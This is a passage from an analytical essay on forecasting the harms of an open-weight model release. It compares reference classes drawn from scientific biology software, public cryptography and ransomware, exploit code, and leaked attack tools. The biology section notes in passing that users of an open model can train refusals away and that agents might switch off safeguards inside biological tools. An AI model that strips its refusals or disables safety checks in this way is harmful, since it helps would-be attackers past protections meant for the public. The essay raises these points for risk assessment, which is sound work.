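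If the ideal class is too small, the forecaster has to use wider ones. Suppose four past releases closely resemble M and one of them led to serious harm, while a broad class has 400 releases and 20 harms. The narrow class gives an estimated rate of 25%, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and the broad class gives 5%, with a standard error of about 1 point. Even if the narrow class matches M perfectly, the broad class's estimate has the smaller expected squared error unless its true rate differs from M's by more than about 22 points. If none of the four close cases had led to harm, the narrow class would be compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate up to 53%.

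In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposes treating this trade-off as a standard problem in statistics. He compares a narrow class to a curve that wiggles through every data point. Because the curve fits the noise in the old data, it predicts new data badly. A class that is too broad is like a straight line through points that lie on a bend. Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity, and Cheng argues that courts can use them to decide which side's class is better.

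The best-known formula is Akaike's Information Criterion,

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of rates that the forecaster estimates and *L* is the probability of the observed record given those rates. The lower figure wins. Suppose that serious misuse followed 6 of 10 image-model releases and 2 of 10 text-model releases. Treating all twenty as one class gives a rate of 40% and an AIC of 28.9. Two classes, with rates of 60% and 20%, give 27.5, so the formula favours separating them. Now halve the data, so that misuse followed 3 of 5 image models and 1 of 5 text models. One class gives 15.5 and two give 15.7, so the formula favours merging them, although the proportions are exactly the same.

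AIC penalises extra classes to guard against noise, which is reasonable, but this makes the method weak for open releases. Burnham and Anderson's *Multimodel Inference* explains that the mathematical case for AIC assumes a large sample, though a variant, AICc, exists for smaller ones. When no case in the data has reached the harm threshold, such as an epidemic that kills 10,000 people, every grouping fits the record perfectly. AIC then always favours the grouping with the fewest classes, even if it puts gene synthesis together with spreadsheets.

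The formula also compares different accounts of the same outcomes, so it can help decide whether to separate image models from text models. It can't show whether M belongs with exploit code or with gene synthesis, because M has no outcomes yet. Cheng also acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best statistical model, so his method only ranks the classes that the parties put forward. That is enough for a court with two opposing sides, but a forecaster working alone may not think of the best class.

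### Choosing the class that suits the argument

Cheng describes a woman who sues over a chemical spill and has to show that it doubled her risk of cancer. She wants to be compared with women under fifty who have no family history of the disease, because their ordinary risk is low. The defendant wants to compare her with smokers, because she smokes. Neither side would propose an irrelevant class, such as women who own blue handbags, so the jury has to choose between two sensible ones, and intuition is of little help. In the July 2026 dispute over open weights, software and weapons were both defensible comparisons, and each side likewise chose the one that favoured its case.

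Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls disputes over which past cases to use "reference class tennis". According to LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view*, he objected that the experiments supporting the outside view used new cases very similar to the old ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping and last year's. The inventions of the internet and agriculture are much less alike. If one person compares the internet to agriculture and another compares it to television, they can't use the outside view to settle which comparison is better.

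In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people should largely stop relying on analogies in debates about AI risk. One of his examples was a podcast in which Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or baby chimpanzee that might maul its owner once grown. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a well-treated AI could turn out dangerous, but it is no evidence that this is likely, and it leaves listeners with a picture of AI that nobody has defended. He wanted detailed arguments about the systems themselves. He accepted that past examples can supply a base rate, but thought them weak evidence until someone searches for all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones.

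Some readers replied that a systematic set of reference classes is less prone to this sort of selection than a loose analogy, though people still have to choose and weight the classes. Another objection was that Barnett's own forecast extrapolated current trends, which also assumes that the future will resemble a chosen part of the past. Yudkowsky has suggested a way to distinguish reference classes from analogies. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is using an analogy. By that standard, earlier image models are a fair reference class for the first test question, but gene synthesis is only an analogy for the third, even though it is the best match in the table.

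Barnett is therefore right about much of the debate, but the complaint is as much a reason to choose better reference classes as to abandon them, because forecasters still can't tell from detailed arguments about a model how many people will try to misuse it.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried the systematic approach on a harder question, whether AI much more capable than humans will cause human extinction by 2070. He collected reference classes ranging from large animals that died out after humans arrived to recalls of cars and drugs, and listed reasons for and against each. Different ways of combining them gave probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is too wide to settle much, but he argues that it is still informative because it shows which comparison someone has to rely on to get a high or a low number. His higher estimates depend heavily on what humans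 have done to other species.

### Structured analogies and the remedies for bias

The best experimental evidence on disciplined comparison comes from *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004). Green and Armstrong suspected that people who forecast by analogy stop looking once they find a case that supports their view. For instance, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine, officials relied on the example of the British port of Milford Haven, which had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

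Green and Armstrong gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a strike threat by nurses and a hostile takeover, disguising the conflicts where necessary. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes. One group simply predicted what had happened. The other group listed as many similar conflicts as they could, noted the similarities and differences, rated how similar each one was from 0 to 10, and matched the outcome of each similar conflict to one of the options. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the highest-rated one as the forecast.

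| Method | Correct forecasts | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% | – |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Structured analogies, two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Part of the benefit came from applying the rule mechanically. In 22 cases the experts made predictions that contradicted their own analogies, and only 25% of those were right, whereas following the rule would have got 45% right. Neither years of experience in conflict management nor discussing the forecasts with others improved accuracy, but thinking of more than one analogy did. Experts with two or more analogies were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those with one.

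These results are encouraging but come from only eight conflicts, and the researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They counted people who could think of no analogies as unaided forecasters, although these people did slightly better than the other unaided forecasters. The experts were also choosing between a few possible outcomes of ordinary disputes. Nobody has shown that the method works for rare catastrophes, where forecasters must distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

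A structured procedure does not remove bias by itself, as Green and Armstrong's later work on climate change showed. They collected 26 past alarms that they considered similar to the alarm over global warming and coded how each had turned out. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), checked the two he knew well. One was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. Green and Armstrong had coded the forecasts of harm from radon as wrong in direction, which would mean that the gas saves lives. A commenter noticed that they had coded none of the 26 alarms as accurate. The steps seemed sound to Gelman, but Green and Armstrong had both chosen the cases and judged them.

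Before looking up how past cases turned out, anyone forecasting harms from open releases should write down the candidate classes and the rule for including cases. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* gives a statistical reason: formulas such as AIC can't correct for overfitting when people design their models after seeing the data, or include a great many models without a positive reason for each.

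Someone who expects a different answer should then add at least one class. This person acts as the opponent that Cheng's method presupposes. For example, a forecaster who favours open weights might begin with scientific software and cryptography, and a critic would add gene synthesis. If the resulting rates roughly agree, the choice of class matters little. If they don't, the forecaster needs to think harder about why. Daniel Kahneman attributes this advice to the Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg in an interview quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023).

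The third precaution is to list the excluded classes and explain each exclusion in terms of the causes of harm. For example, the list might say that cryptography conceals an attack but does not help anyone make a pathogen, which a critic can dispute, unlike a bare "not comparable." The list is especially important because nobody can be fully blind to the outcomes. Anyone qualified to forecast cyberattacks already knows which leaked tools caused billions of dollars in damage, and will have that in mind when deciding which cases are similar.

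## Scientific software and public cryptography

People who expect open-weight models to do little harm can point to scientific software and public cryptography, which spread just as freely. Scientists have shared databases and modelling programs for half a century, although some of them could help a weapons programme. Programmers have shared strong ciphers since the early 1990s, over the objections of police and intelligence agencies. The common claim that nothing terrible came of either is true of scientific software as far as anyone knows, but hardly anyone has checked. For cryptography, the claim was fair until about 2015, but it leaves out the largest harm, which officials did not forecast.

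### How many biology tools there are

The Protein Data Bank has published the shapes of proteins since 1971, and GenBank has published gene sequences since 1982. Free programs such as GROMACS and AutoDock simulate how molecules move and bind to each other. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The company released the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, and two of its developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024, when the Nobel committee said more than two million people had used it. This reference class therefore already includes some narrow open-weight AI models.

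The research organisation RAND and a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recently counted AI biological tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that they found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment. They rated each one's misuse potential, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "amber", meaning that they warrant case-by-case follow-up. Several red tools can, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. More than 60% of the red tools (at least eight) are open source.

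The other count, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers models released since September 2024. The researchers used language models to sift about 34,000 papers and found 1,196 models. About 23% have open weights, 58% have open code for running them, and 3.8% are available only through a programming interface. Only 3.2%, or roughly 38 models, have any documented safeguard, and more than half of those are general-purpose language models from the leading laboratories. Among all other models, the share is 1.4%. An earlier count, Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, also found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models.

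Fine-tuning may undo even these safeguards. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left certain viral sequences out of its training data, but Epoch AI points out that anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing kind of data.

The two counts overlap in time and use similar categories, so a forecaster who added them would count many models twice. Both also miss most of what drug companies build for themselves. They are good enough for a rough denominator of more than a thousand AI tools, a few hundred of them with open weights.

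Neither group set out to count misuse, and the known cases are few and ambiguous. US Senate investigators reported in 1995 that the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway that year, had tried to buy molecular modelling software from American companies. Sarin dates from the 1930s, so the cult did not need a computer to design it. In 2022 the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described an experiment in which its staff set a drug-design program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours the program generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The staff made none of them. These cases show that people willing to commit mass murder have wanted such software and that it might be useful to them, but the software did not cause harm in either case.

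### Why the clean record is weak evidence

There is a good case for using this class. The tools cannot be withdrawn once released, most have no safeguards, and some could contribute to a deliberate epidemic, the harm in the third test question. Openness alone has not led to an attack despite many opportunities, probably because turning a digital design into a working pathogen is difficult. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report by the US National Academies, also found that the designs themselves are limited, concluding that AI models could not yet accurately predict how a pathogen causes disease. Anyone using an open language model to cause an epidemic would face the same obstacles, so perhaps these models will not lead to attacks either.

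The record would probably look clean even if the danger were several times larger. Suppose that two million people use these tools, that one in 500,000 of them tries to make a weapon each year, and that 1% of attempts succeed. That makes four attempts a year and one success every 25 years. The chance of no success in five years is then e^(−0.2), or 82%. If attempts were ten times rarer, the chance would be 98%. Five years without a success therefore favour the lower attempt rate by odds of only 1.2 to 1.

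Failed attempts would be much better evidence, since there would be about twenty of them in the first world and two in the second. But someone who runs a simulation at home and gives up leaves no trace investigators would find, and crime statistics have no category for such attempts. The few that come to light, like Aum Shinrikyo's, tend to be discovered because the group did something else that drew the police.

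The record is also short for the advanced tools, which matter most. According to Zakaria, most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the survey. A forecaster who cites fifty years of open databases is mostly citing years before the dangerous capabilities existed.

The share of users who attempt misuse, *a* in the formula *N* × *a* × *s* × *v*, was low for scientific software partly because its difficulty limited who could use it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from an association of the leading AI companies, lists what a person must do to get a result from an advanced tool: know which tool suits the task, type commands into a terminal, prepare the input files, write scripts to connect programs and interpret the output. Nearly everyone who could do this had years of training, a career to lose, colleagues who might notice misuse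 and usually no wish to hurt anyone. The value of *a* may therefore not stay the same when the software becomes easy to use.

### What changes when a general model runs the tools

A general-purpose model can do much of this work for an untrained user. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested how much of it seven closed and open-weight language models could do when set up as agents that could take actions such as searching the web or running code.

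The first part of the study had 61 questions about which tool to use. Of these, 32 named only a function, such as predicting the structure of a protein, and many of the models scored around 80%. The other 29 described a biological goal that carried some risk, and every model did worse on them. In the second part, the agents had to use two tools rated as a high priority in the RAND index. One predicts how a virus might escape antibodies and the other designs proteins. The agents could often complete these simple tasks, but most could not do so every time. Many failures came from mishandled data and other mistakes that agents make when working alone.

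When Lee and colleagues added more biological knowledge to the request, to imitate a better-informed user, the models' performance did not reliably improve. On these tasks, then, a knowledgeable user would have had less of an advantage than one might expect. The closed models often refused, or a filter stopped them, especially when a task involved viral proteins. Users of an open model can train such refusals away, so for M the forecaster should look at how well the models did when they answered.

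Other tests support the same conclusion. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with biologists who had doctorates. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. The Frontier Model Forum adds that agents may be able to ignore or switch off safeguards inside a biological tool, or rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. If so, the few safeguards that Epoch AI found would offer even less protection.

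All of these results concern work on a computer. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also covers laboratory work. It summarises three studies of people without expertise. In a randomised trial, access to language models from around mid-2025 made no significant difference to how well novices carried out laboratory tasks. A second study found higher completion rates with a model but was too small to be conclusive. The third found a substantial benefit, but for biology done on a computer. Automated laboratories might eventually remove the need for laboratory skills. NTI's experts say these laboratories can currently run particular procedures but can't handle the variety of a researcher's work. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues on similar grounds that the nearer-term danger comes more from well-funded groups that can pair an AI agent with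 automated equipment than from amateurs.

How much the general model adds depends on whether the people who can do the laboratory work can already use the software, which none of these studies measured. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 would-be attackers could do the laboratory work, and that a general model raises the share of all 10,000 who can run the design tools from 5% to 60%. If the two skills are unrelated, the number who can do both rises from 5 to 60, a twelvefold increase. But laboratory skills and software skills usually come from the same training. If 80 of the 100 could already run the tools, the model can raise the number who can do both to 100 at most, an increase of a quarter. Anyone who quotes the twelvefold figure is assuming that many people who can do the laboratory work lack only the software skills.

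This class's record is reasonable evidence that trained scientists rarely turn their tools into weapons, and M will have many such users, but it is almost no evidence about people who first enter the field through M. For them, the forecaster needs to estimate how many have the intent, using the record of terrorism, and how many would get through the laboratory stage, using trials like the ones NTI describes.

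### The encryption disputes

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary computer users encryption as strong as a government's. It soon spread abroad. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition at the time, and federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had exported PGP illegally. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

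In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each kept half of the key. Police with a court order could combine the halves and listen. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the police access and keep the encryption. Hardly anyone wanted the chip anyway, and the government gave up on it.

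For most of the 1990s, US export controls usually limited American companies to selling weak encryption abroad, with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as much work to find as a 40-bit key. The government took commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000. The controls also did some harm. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak export-era keys, because the old code was still there.

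Louis Freeh, who directed the FBI from 1993 to 2001, warned Congress that uncrackable encryption would let drug lords, terrorists and violent gangs plan their crimes with impunity. One of his successors, James Comey, revived the warning in 2014 and spoke of police "going dark". Their warnings contain two testable predictions, that investigators will meet encryption they can't break and that more crimes will succeed because of it.

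### Whether the police went dark

The first part has unusually good data. Since 2000, the federal courts have had to report how many wiretaps involved encryption and whether it stopped investigators from reading or hearing the messages. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2004* lists two such wiretaps, and investigators obtained the plain text in both. From 2000 to 2011 there were 109, and encryption blocked none of them, according to The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps were foiled by encryption for the first time in 2012*. In 2013, investigators encountered encryption 41 times and failed to get past it in nine cases, according to International Business Times' *Phone Wiretaps Increase As Cost Of Warrants Drops by 25%*.

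The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used the figures for 2015 to rebut the government's warnings. State investigators had encountered encryption seven times that year, down from 22, and federal investigators six times in 1,403 wiretaps. The rebuttal was correct on the evidence available in 2016. A year later, state cases alone jumped to 57, as the security company Sophos noticed. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2021* lists 176 state and 183 federal cases, and its *Wiretap Report 2025* lists more than 500 state and federal cases combined.

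| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Investigators could not read | Share that met encryption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | 4 | 0.4% | The Verge Today |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | at least 4 | 0.3% | The Intercept, U.S. Courts |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 | 22% | U.S. Courts, U.S. Courts |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 26% | U.S. Courts, U.S. Courts |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 30% | U.S. Courts |

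Between 2015 and 2025 the share rose almost a hundredfold. The first part of the officials' forecast was therefore wrong for two decades and then came largely true, so the 2015 figures no longer show the outcome. The choice of exposure unit matters here too. The number of encrypted wiretaps fell by 14% between 2024 and 2025, but the total number of wiretaps fell even faster, so police met encryption in a larger share of their wiretaps.

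The true share is uncertain. The encryption figures come from prosecutors' reports, and the courts received no report for 329 of the wiretaps authorised in 2025. Excluding those wiretaps, the share is 37%. A study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, found that every county prosecutor may interpret the reporting form differently. Investigators who know that a suspect uses an encrypted app may also decide not to request a wiretap, and the forms don't record those cases. None of these problems is big enough to produce a hundredfold rise.

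The ciphers hardly changed in those years, but they became easier to use. In 1999 the researchers Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP, and only a third of them managed it. In the mid-2010s Apple began to encrypt the contents of iPhones by default, and WhatsApp did the same for the messages of about a billion people, who didn't have to do anything. This history is useful for forecasting harm from an open model because it shows that a capability can be public for twenty years with little visible effect and then matter a great deal once somebody makes it usable by people without skill. A general model could do this for biological software.

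There is much less evidence for the second part of the forecast, that more criminals would escape. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests by the end of 2025, 3% more than the year before, although there were 24% fewer wiretaps and investigators could read a smaller share of them. This doesn't suggest that more criminals were escaping, but arrests are a crude measure. They can follow long after a wiretap, one large case can produce hundreds, and the count leaves out investigations that never got as far as a wiretap. Still, hindering the police does not in itself harm a victim, and no one has produced a count of victims.

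The FBI overcounted the devices it could not open. It told Congress and the public that in the 2017 financial year it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices for which it had legal authority. In May 2018 it admitted that the figure was wrong, after *The Washington Post* reported that the correct one was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The bureau had kept its records in three databases and counted many of the same devices more than once. Forecasters usually worry that harms go unrecorded, but by the newspaper's estimate this count was about four to eight times too high, and the FBI was using it to support a request for new powers.

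### Ransomware

While officials worried about secret messages, criminals began using ciphers in ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Early versions were weak because the program contained the key, and an expert could extract it. Public-key cryptography removes this weakness by using one key to encrypt and another to decrypt. The attacker puts only the encryption key in the software and keeps the other, so the victim can't recover the files by taking the program apart.

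The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described this kind of ransomware attack in 1996 and built a working example in their laboratory. They also suggested tighter control of access to cryptographic tools. Their forecast played almost no part in the public debate, which was about wiretaps. Large-scale attacks of this kind began with CryptoLocker in 2013, by which time criminals could conveniently collect ransoms in bitcoin. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that victims paid more than $1 billion in ransoms in 2023. The total damage is far higher. In 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, cost its owner about $3 billion.

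That single incident would satisfy the second test question, which has a $1 billion threshold, if the question were about public ciphers instead of M. In ransomware the encryption itself does the damage, contrary to the usual view that a cipher can only conceal a crime. Cryptography is therefore a somewhat better analogue for the cyber question than its role in protecting secrets suggests, though it doesn't help attackers break in. They need other means for that, including in some cases leaked ransomware code.

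Total harm far exceeds marginal harm in this case. The methods had been in textbooks since the late 1970s, and any competent programmer could have written a cipher from them, so Zimmermann's release of PGP probably caused no additional attacks. Ransomware gangs can also do without encryption, and many now steal files and threaten to publish them. The same ciphers protect nearly every payment and password on the internet. A forecaster who attributed all ransomware harm to the publication of ciphers would be making the mistake that Kapoor and colleagues' framework for marginal risk is meant to prevent.

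The CryptoLocker ransomware came 22 years after PGP. A careful forecaster in 1991 who used a five-year window, as the test questions about cyber incidents and epidemics do, would have correctly predicted no harm from ransomware, because it depended on a way to collect ransoms that did not yet exist. For an open model, this is a reason to report a longer window alongside the short one and to set aside some probability for harms nobody has listed. How much to set aside is a guess, since one surprise in one technology isn't enough to estimate a rate.

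### Publishing a cipher and publishing an attack

The encryption disputes concerned ciphers that protect the people who use them. Publishing a good new cipher doesn't make anyone's existing secrets easier to read, but publishing a way to break an old one exposes everyone who still relies on it until they replace it. Supporters of open models who cite these disputes are relying on examples of the first kind of publication, while the events of December 2026 concerned the second.

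On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and which the US government wants everyone to adopt sooner. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The government's messages were less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat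 to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

The companies do publish some findings of this sort. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither put any system in use at risk. The difference between July and December fits Shevlane and Dafoe's account of when publication helps attackers. Nothing needed repair in July, whereas the repair available in December takes years to install. Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves planned to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, but most organisations have fewer engineers.

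An open-weight model can be either kind of publication, depending on what it can do and for whom. Someone who runs a model on their own computer keeps their questions private, much as a PGP user did, without threatening anyone else's secrets. But a model that can find the December weaknesses is close to a published attack. Whoever downloads it still has to pay for the computing and ask the right questions, which delays the attack. But they can also use the model to look for the next weakness, which a paper about a single flaw doesn't let them do. The companies evidently see the connection, because they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, though developers can't enforce such safeguards once the weights are public.

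The strongest opposing argument is one that Anthropic and OpenAI make for continuing the research. They argue that systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Open models would let many more people test these systems. This is a good argument when defenders can act on what they learn as fast as attackers can. But if a laboratory released a model with this ability in January 2027, and open models caught up in four to seven months, as AISI estimated for cyber skills in general, anyone could start searching for the weaknesses between May and August. The two companies would be finishing their migration at about that time, while many hospitals, banks and local governments would barely have begun. Mathematical ability may spread faster or slower than cyber skills.

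For the cyber question, attacks on deployed systems are a closer comparison for M's ability to break things, and most of the experience with those attacks comes from exploit code. The low harm that followed the release of PGP is therefore the wrong record to use.

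## Exploit code and leaked attack tools

Exploit code is the closest match for the cyber question, about an incident costing more than $1 billion, and it has much better data than the other reference classes. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what its makers never intended, such as read another person's files. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a *patch* is a change to the program that removes it. Most flaws that researchers report get a number in a public register, the CVE list, so forecasters can count them, look up which ones have public exploit code and check which ones attackers used.

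### How often a published flaw leads to an attack

Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, checked 75,807 numbered flaws from a six-year period against two public collections of exploit code. They found code for 3,164 of them and estimated that 4.1% of flaws get public exploit code within a year. When code appeared, the median delay was two days and the mean was 91 days.

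The share of flaws with exploit code depends on where researchers look. Jay Jacobs and colleagues searched more widely and found code for 12.8% of about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. Attackers had used 5.5% of the flaws. The group then built the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model that estimates each flaw's chance of attack. Their first EPSS paper covered 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018, and attackers used 3.7% of those within a year. By the end of 2022, the group had evidence of attacks on 6.4% of the roughly 192,000 flaws in the register.

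These percentages are mostly based on attempts that security sensors detected. An attempt may fail, and a successful attack may go undetected, so none of the figures is a rate of harm.

Attackers have also become quicker. According to VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines*, about 29% of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 had been attacked on or before the day they became public, up from 24% the year before.

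In the 2009–2018 sample, only about half of the flaws that attackers used had public exploit code. Attackers used roughly 2,100 of the 9,700 flaws with public code (21%) and about 2,100 of the 66,300 without it (3%), so flaws with public code were about seven times as likely to be attacked.

### How much of the difference publication causes

People write exploits for flaws that are already worth attacking, so we can't conclude that publishing an exploit makes an attack seven times as likely. Suppose attackers use 20% of 100 flaws in popular programs and 1% of 900 flaws in obscure ones. If researchers write exploits for exactly the 100 flaws in popular programs, flaws with published exploits will be twenty times as likely to be attacked, even if no attacker reads the researchers' code.

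Two other things inflate the ratio. Some public code is a copy of what attackers were already using, so the attack came first. Security companies also write detection rules for flaws with public code, which makes attacks on those flaws easier to see.

There are three imperfect ways to correct for this. One is to control for features such as the vendor, the type of flaw and the number of references to it, as the first EPSS model did. With these controls, a published demonstration of an exploit multiplied the odds of attack by about 4.5, and a ready-to-use exploit by about 7.4. The raw odds ratio in the older sample is about 8.4. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that these features explain part of the gap. The model can't adjust for anything it has no data on, such as a researcher's hunch that criminals will want a particular flaw.

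In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone announced them, for ten months on average. After the announcements, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Because the comparison followed the same flaws over time, differences in how attractive flaws are to attackers can't explain the rise. But an announcement usually brings a description, a patch and exploit code at about the same time, so the rise can't be attributed to the code alone. The sample is also limited to flaws that someone had already found worth attacking.

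The third study is the most useful for estimating marginal risk. In 2015 Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared flaws whose finders published everything immediately with flaws whose finders first told only a limited circle. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more targets, but their total volume stayed about the same. If that holds generally, publication does most of its damage in the first weeks, when few people have installed a patch, and adds less over five years than the raw ratio implies. Some selection bias remains because the finders chose how to disclose. Given this evidence, a multiplier of two or three for public exploit code seems fair, but it is a judgement and no study has measured it.

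### Three leaks

Researchers publish most exploit code to show that a flaw is real, but leaked attack tools come from criminals or spies who built them to work against real targets. The three best-known leaks of the past decade each led to attacks within weeks.

| Leak | Date | Notable attack that followed | Delay | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai source code | 30 September 2016 | Dyn, 21 October 2016 | 21 days | No reliable total; Sony lost about $2.7 million |
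| US National Security Agency tools | 14 April 2017 | WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 28 days | Estimates from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion |
| US National Security Agency tools | 14 April 2017 | NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | 74 days | About $10 billion |
| Babuk ransomware code | 3 September 2021 | A ransomware campaign that Cisco noticed on 12 October 2021 | 39 days | No reliable total |

The Mirai malware took over home cameras and routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. One of its makers posted the code online, apparently to make it harder to prove that the code was his. Three weeks later, someone else used it against Dyn, a company that directs traffic for other sites, and many Americans could not reach Twitter or Netflix. Attackers were still using descendants of Mirai in 2025 to launch some of the largest attacks of this kind.

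The 2017 leak came from a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had obtained hacking tools from the National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch for the most important flaw the tools exploited on 14 March, a month before the leak. Many organisations still had not installed it when WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch's release, or when NotPetya struck 105 days after it. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. Both attacks spread from machine to machine without anyone choosing the next victim, so NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine, also paralysed the shipping company Maersk.

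NotPetya dominates the losses, so an average of the damage over many leaks would mostly reflect that one attack. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported a White House estimate of $10 billion in damage, at least two and a half times the highest common estimate for WannaCry. Six large companies accounted for about $2.3 billion of the NotPetya total, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck.

Some of this damage would have happened even if the code had never become public. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, using a method from a free program that a French researcher had published years earlier, so it would have done some of its damage without the leaked tool. Mirai's makers had launched large attacks before they posted the code. The Babuk gang had collected up to $13 million in ransoms before its code leaked, according to US prosecutors. But the Babuk leak did create new attackers,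 and by mid-2023 the security company SentinelOne had found ten ransomware families that drew on the code. The leak also helped some victims, because the antivirus company Avast used the leaked code and keys to build a free decryption tool.

One of the three leaks led to a billion-dollar incident, but people remember these three because of what followed. The share falls if we add less famous leaks, such as the 2015 leak from the Italian surveillance company Hacking Team or the 2022 leak of the Conti gang's ransomware. Counting exploits instead of leaks gives a rate of about 1 in 1,600, some 500 times lower than 1 in 3. Householder and colleagues found about 3,000 flaws with public exploit code in six years, and at least two such flaws led to billion-dollar incidents in roughly the same period. One was behind the 2017 attacks. Another, in web software, let thieves into the credit bureau Equifax,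 and that breach eventually cost about $1.4 billion.

The test model M can produce many exploits, so a collection of tools is the better exposure unit. But the National Security Agency had selected its tools for their power, and they were already finished when they leaked, whereas M's users would have to find the flaws and build the tools themselves.

### When to publish

Security researchers have argued for decades about how long to keep a flaw secret. In 2008 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled this as a game between a vendor, which decides when to release the patch, and a public body, which decides when to announce the flaw. In their model, a vendor left alone typically releases the patch too late, because its customers bear most of the damage.

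Suppose a secret flaw costs users $50,000 a day because a few attackers find it independently, and the vendor loses a tenth of that in lost business. Finishing the patch a day sooner costs the vendor $20,000. It won't spend that much to save $5,000, although society would be $30,000 better off. Now suppose a public body will announce the flaw on a fixed date, after which an unpatched flaw costs users $500,000 a day. Missing the date would cost the vendor $50,000 a day, so it hurries. If it meets the deadline, the threat of disclosure has sped up the patch without anyone suffering the extra damage. The best delay before disclosure is therefore usually shorter than the vendor would like, but long enough for it to write a patch. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles reports of flaws, generally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90.

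In a later study, Arora, Telang and two colleagues found that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

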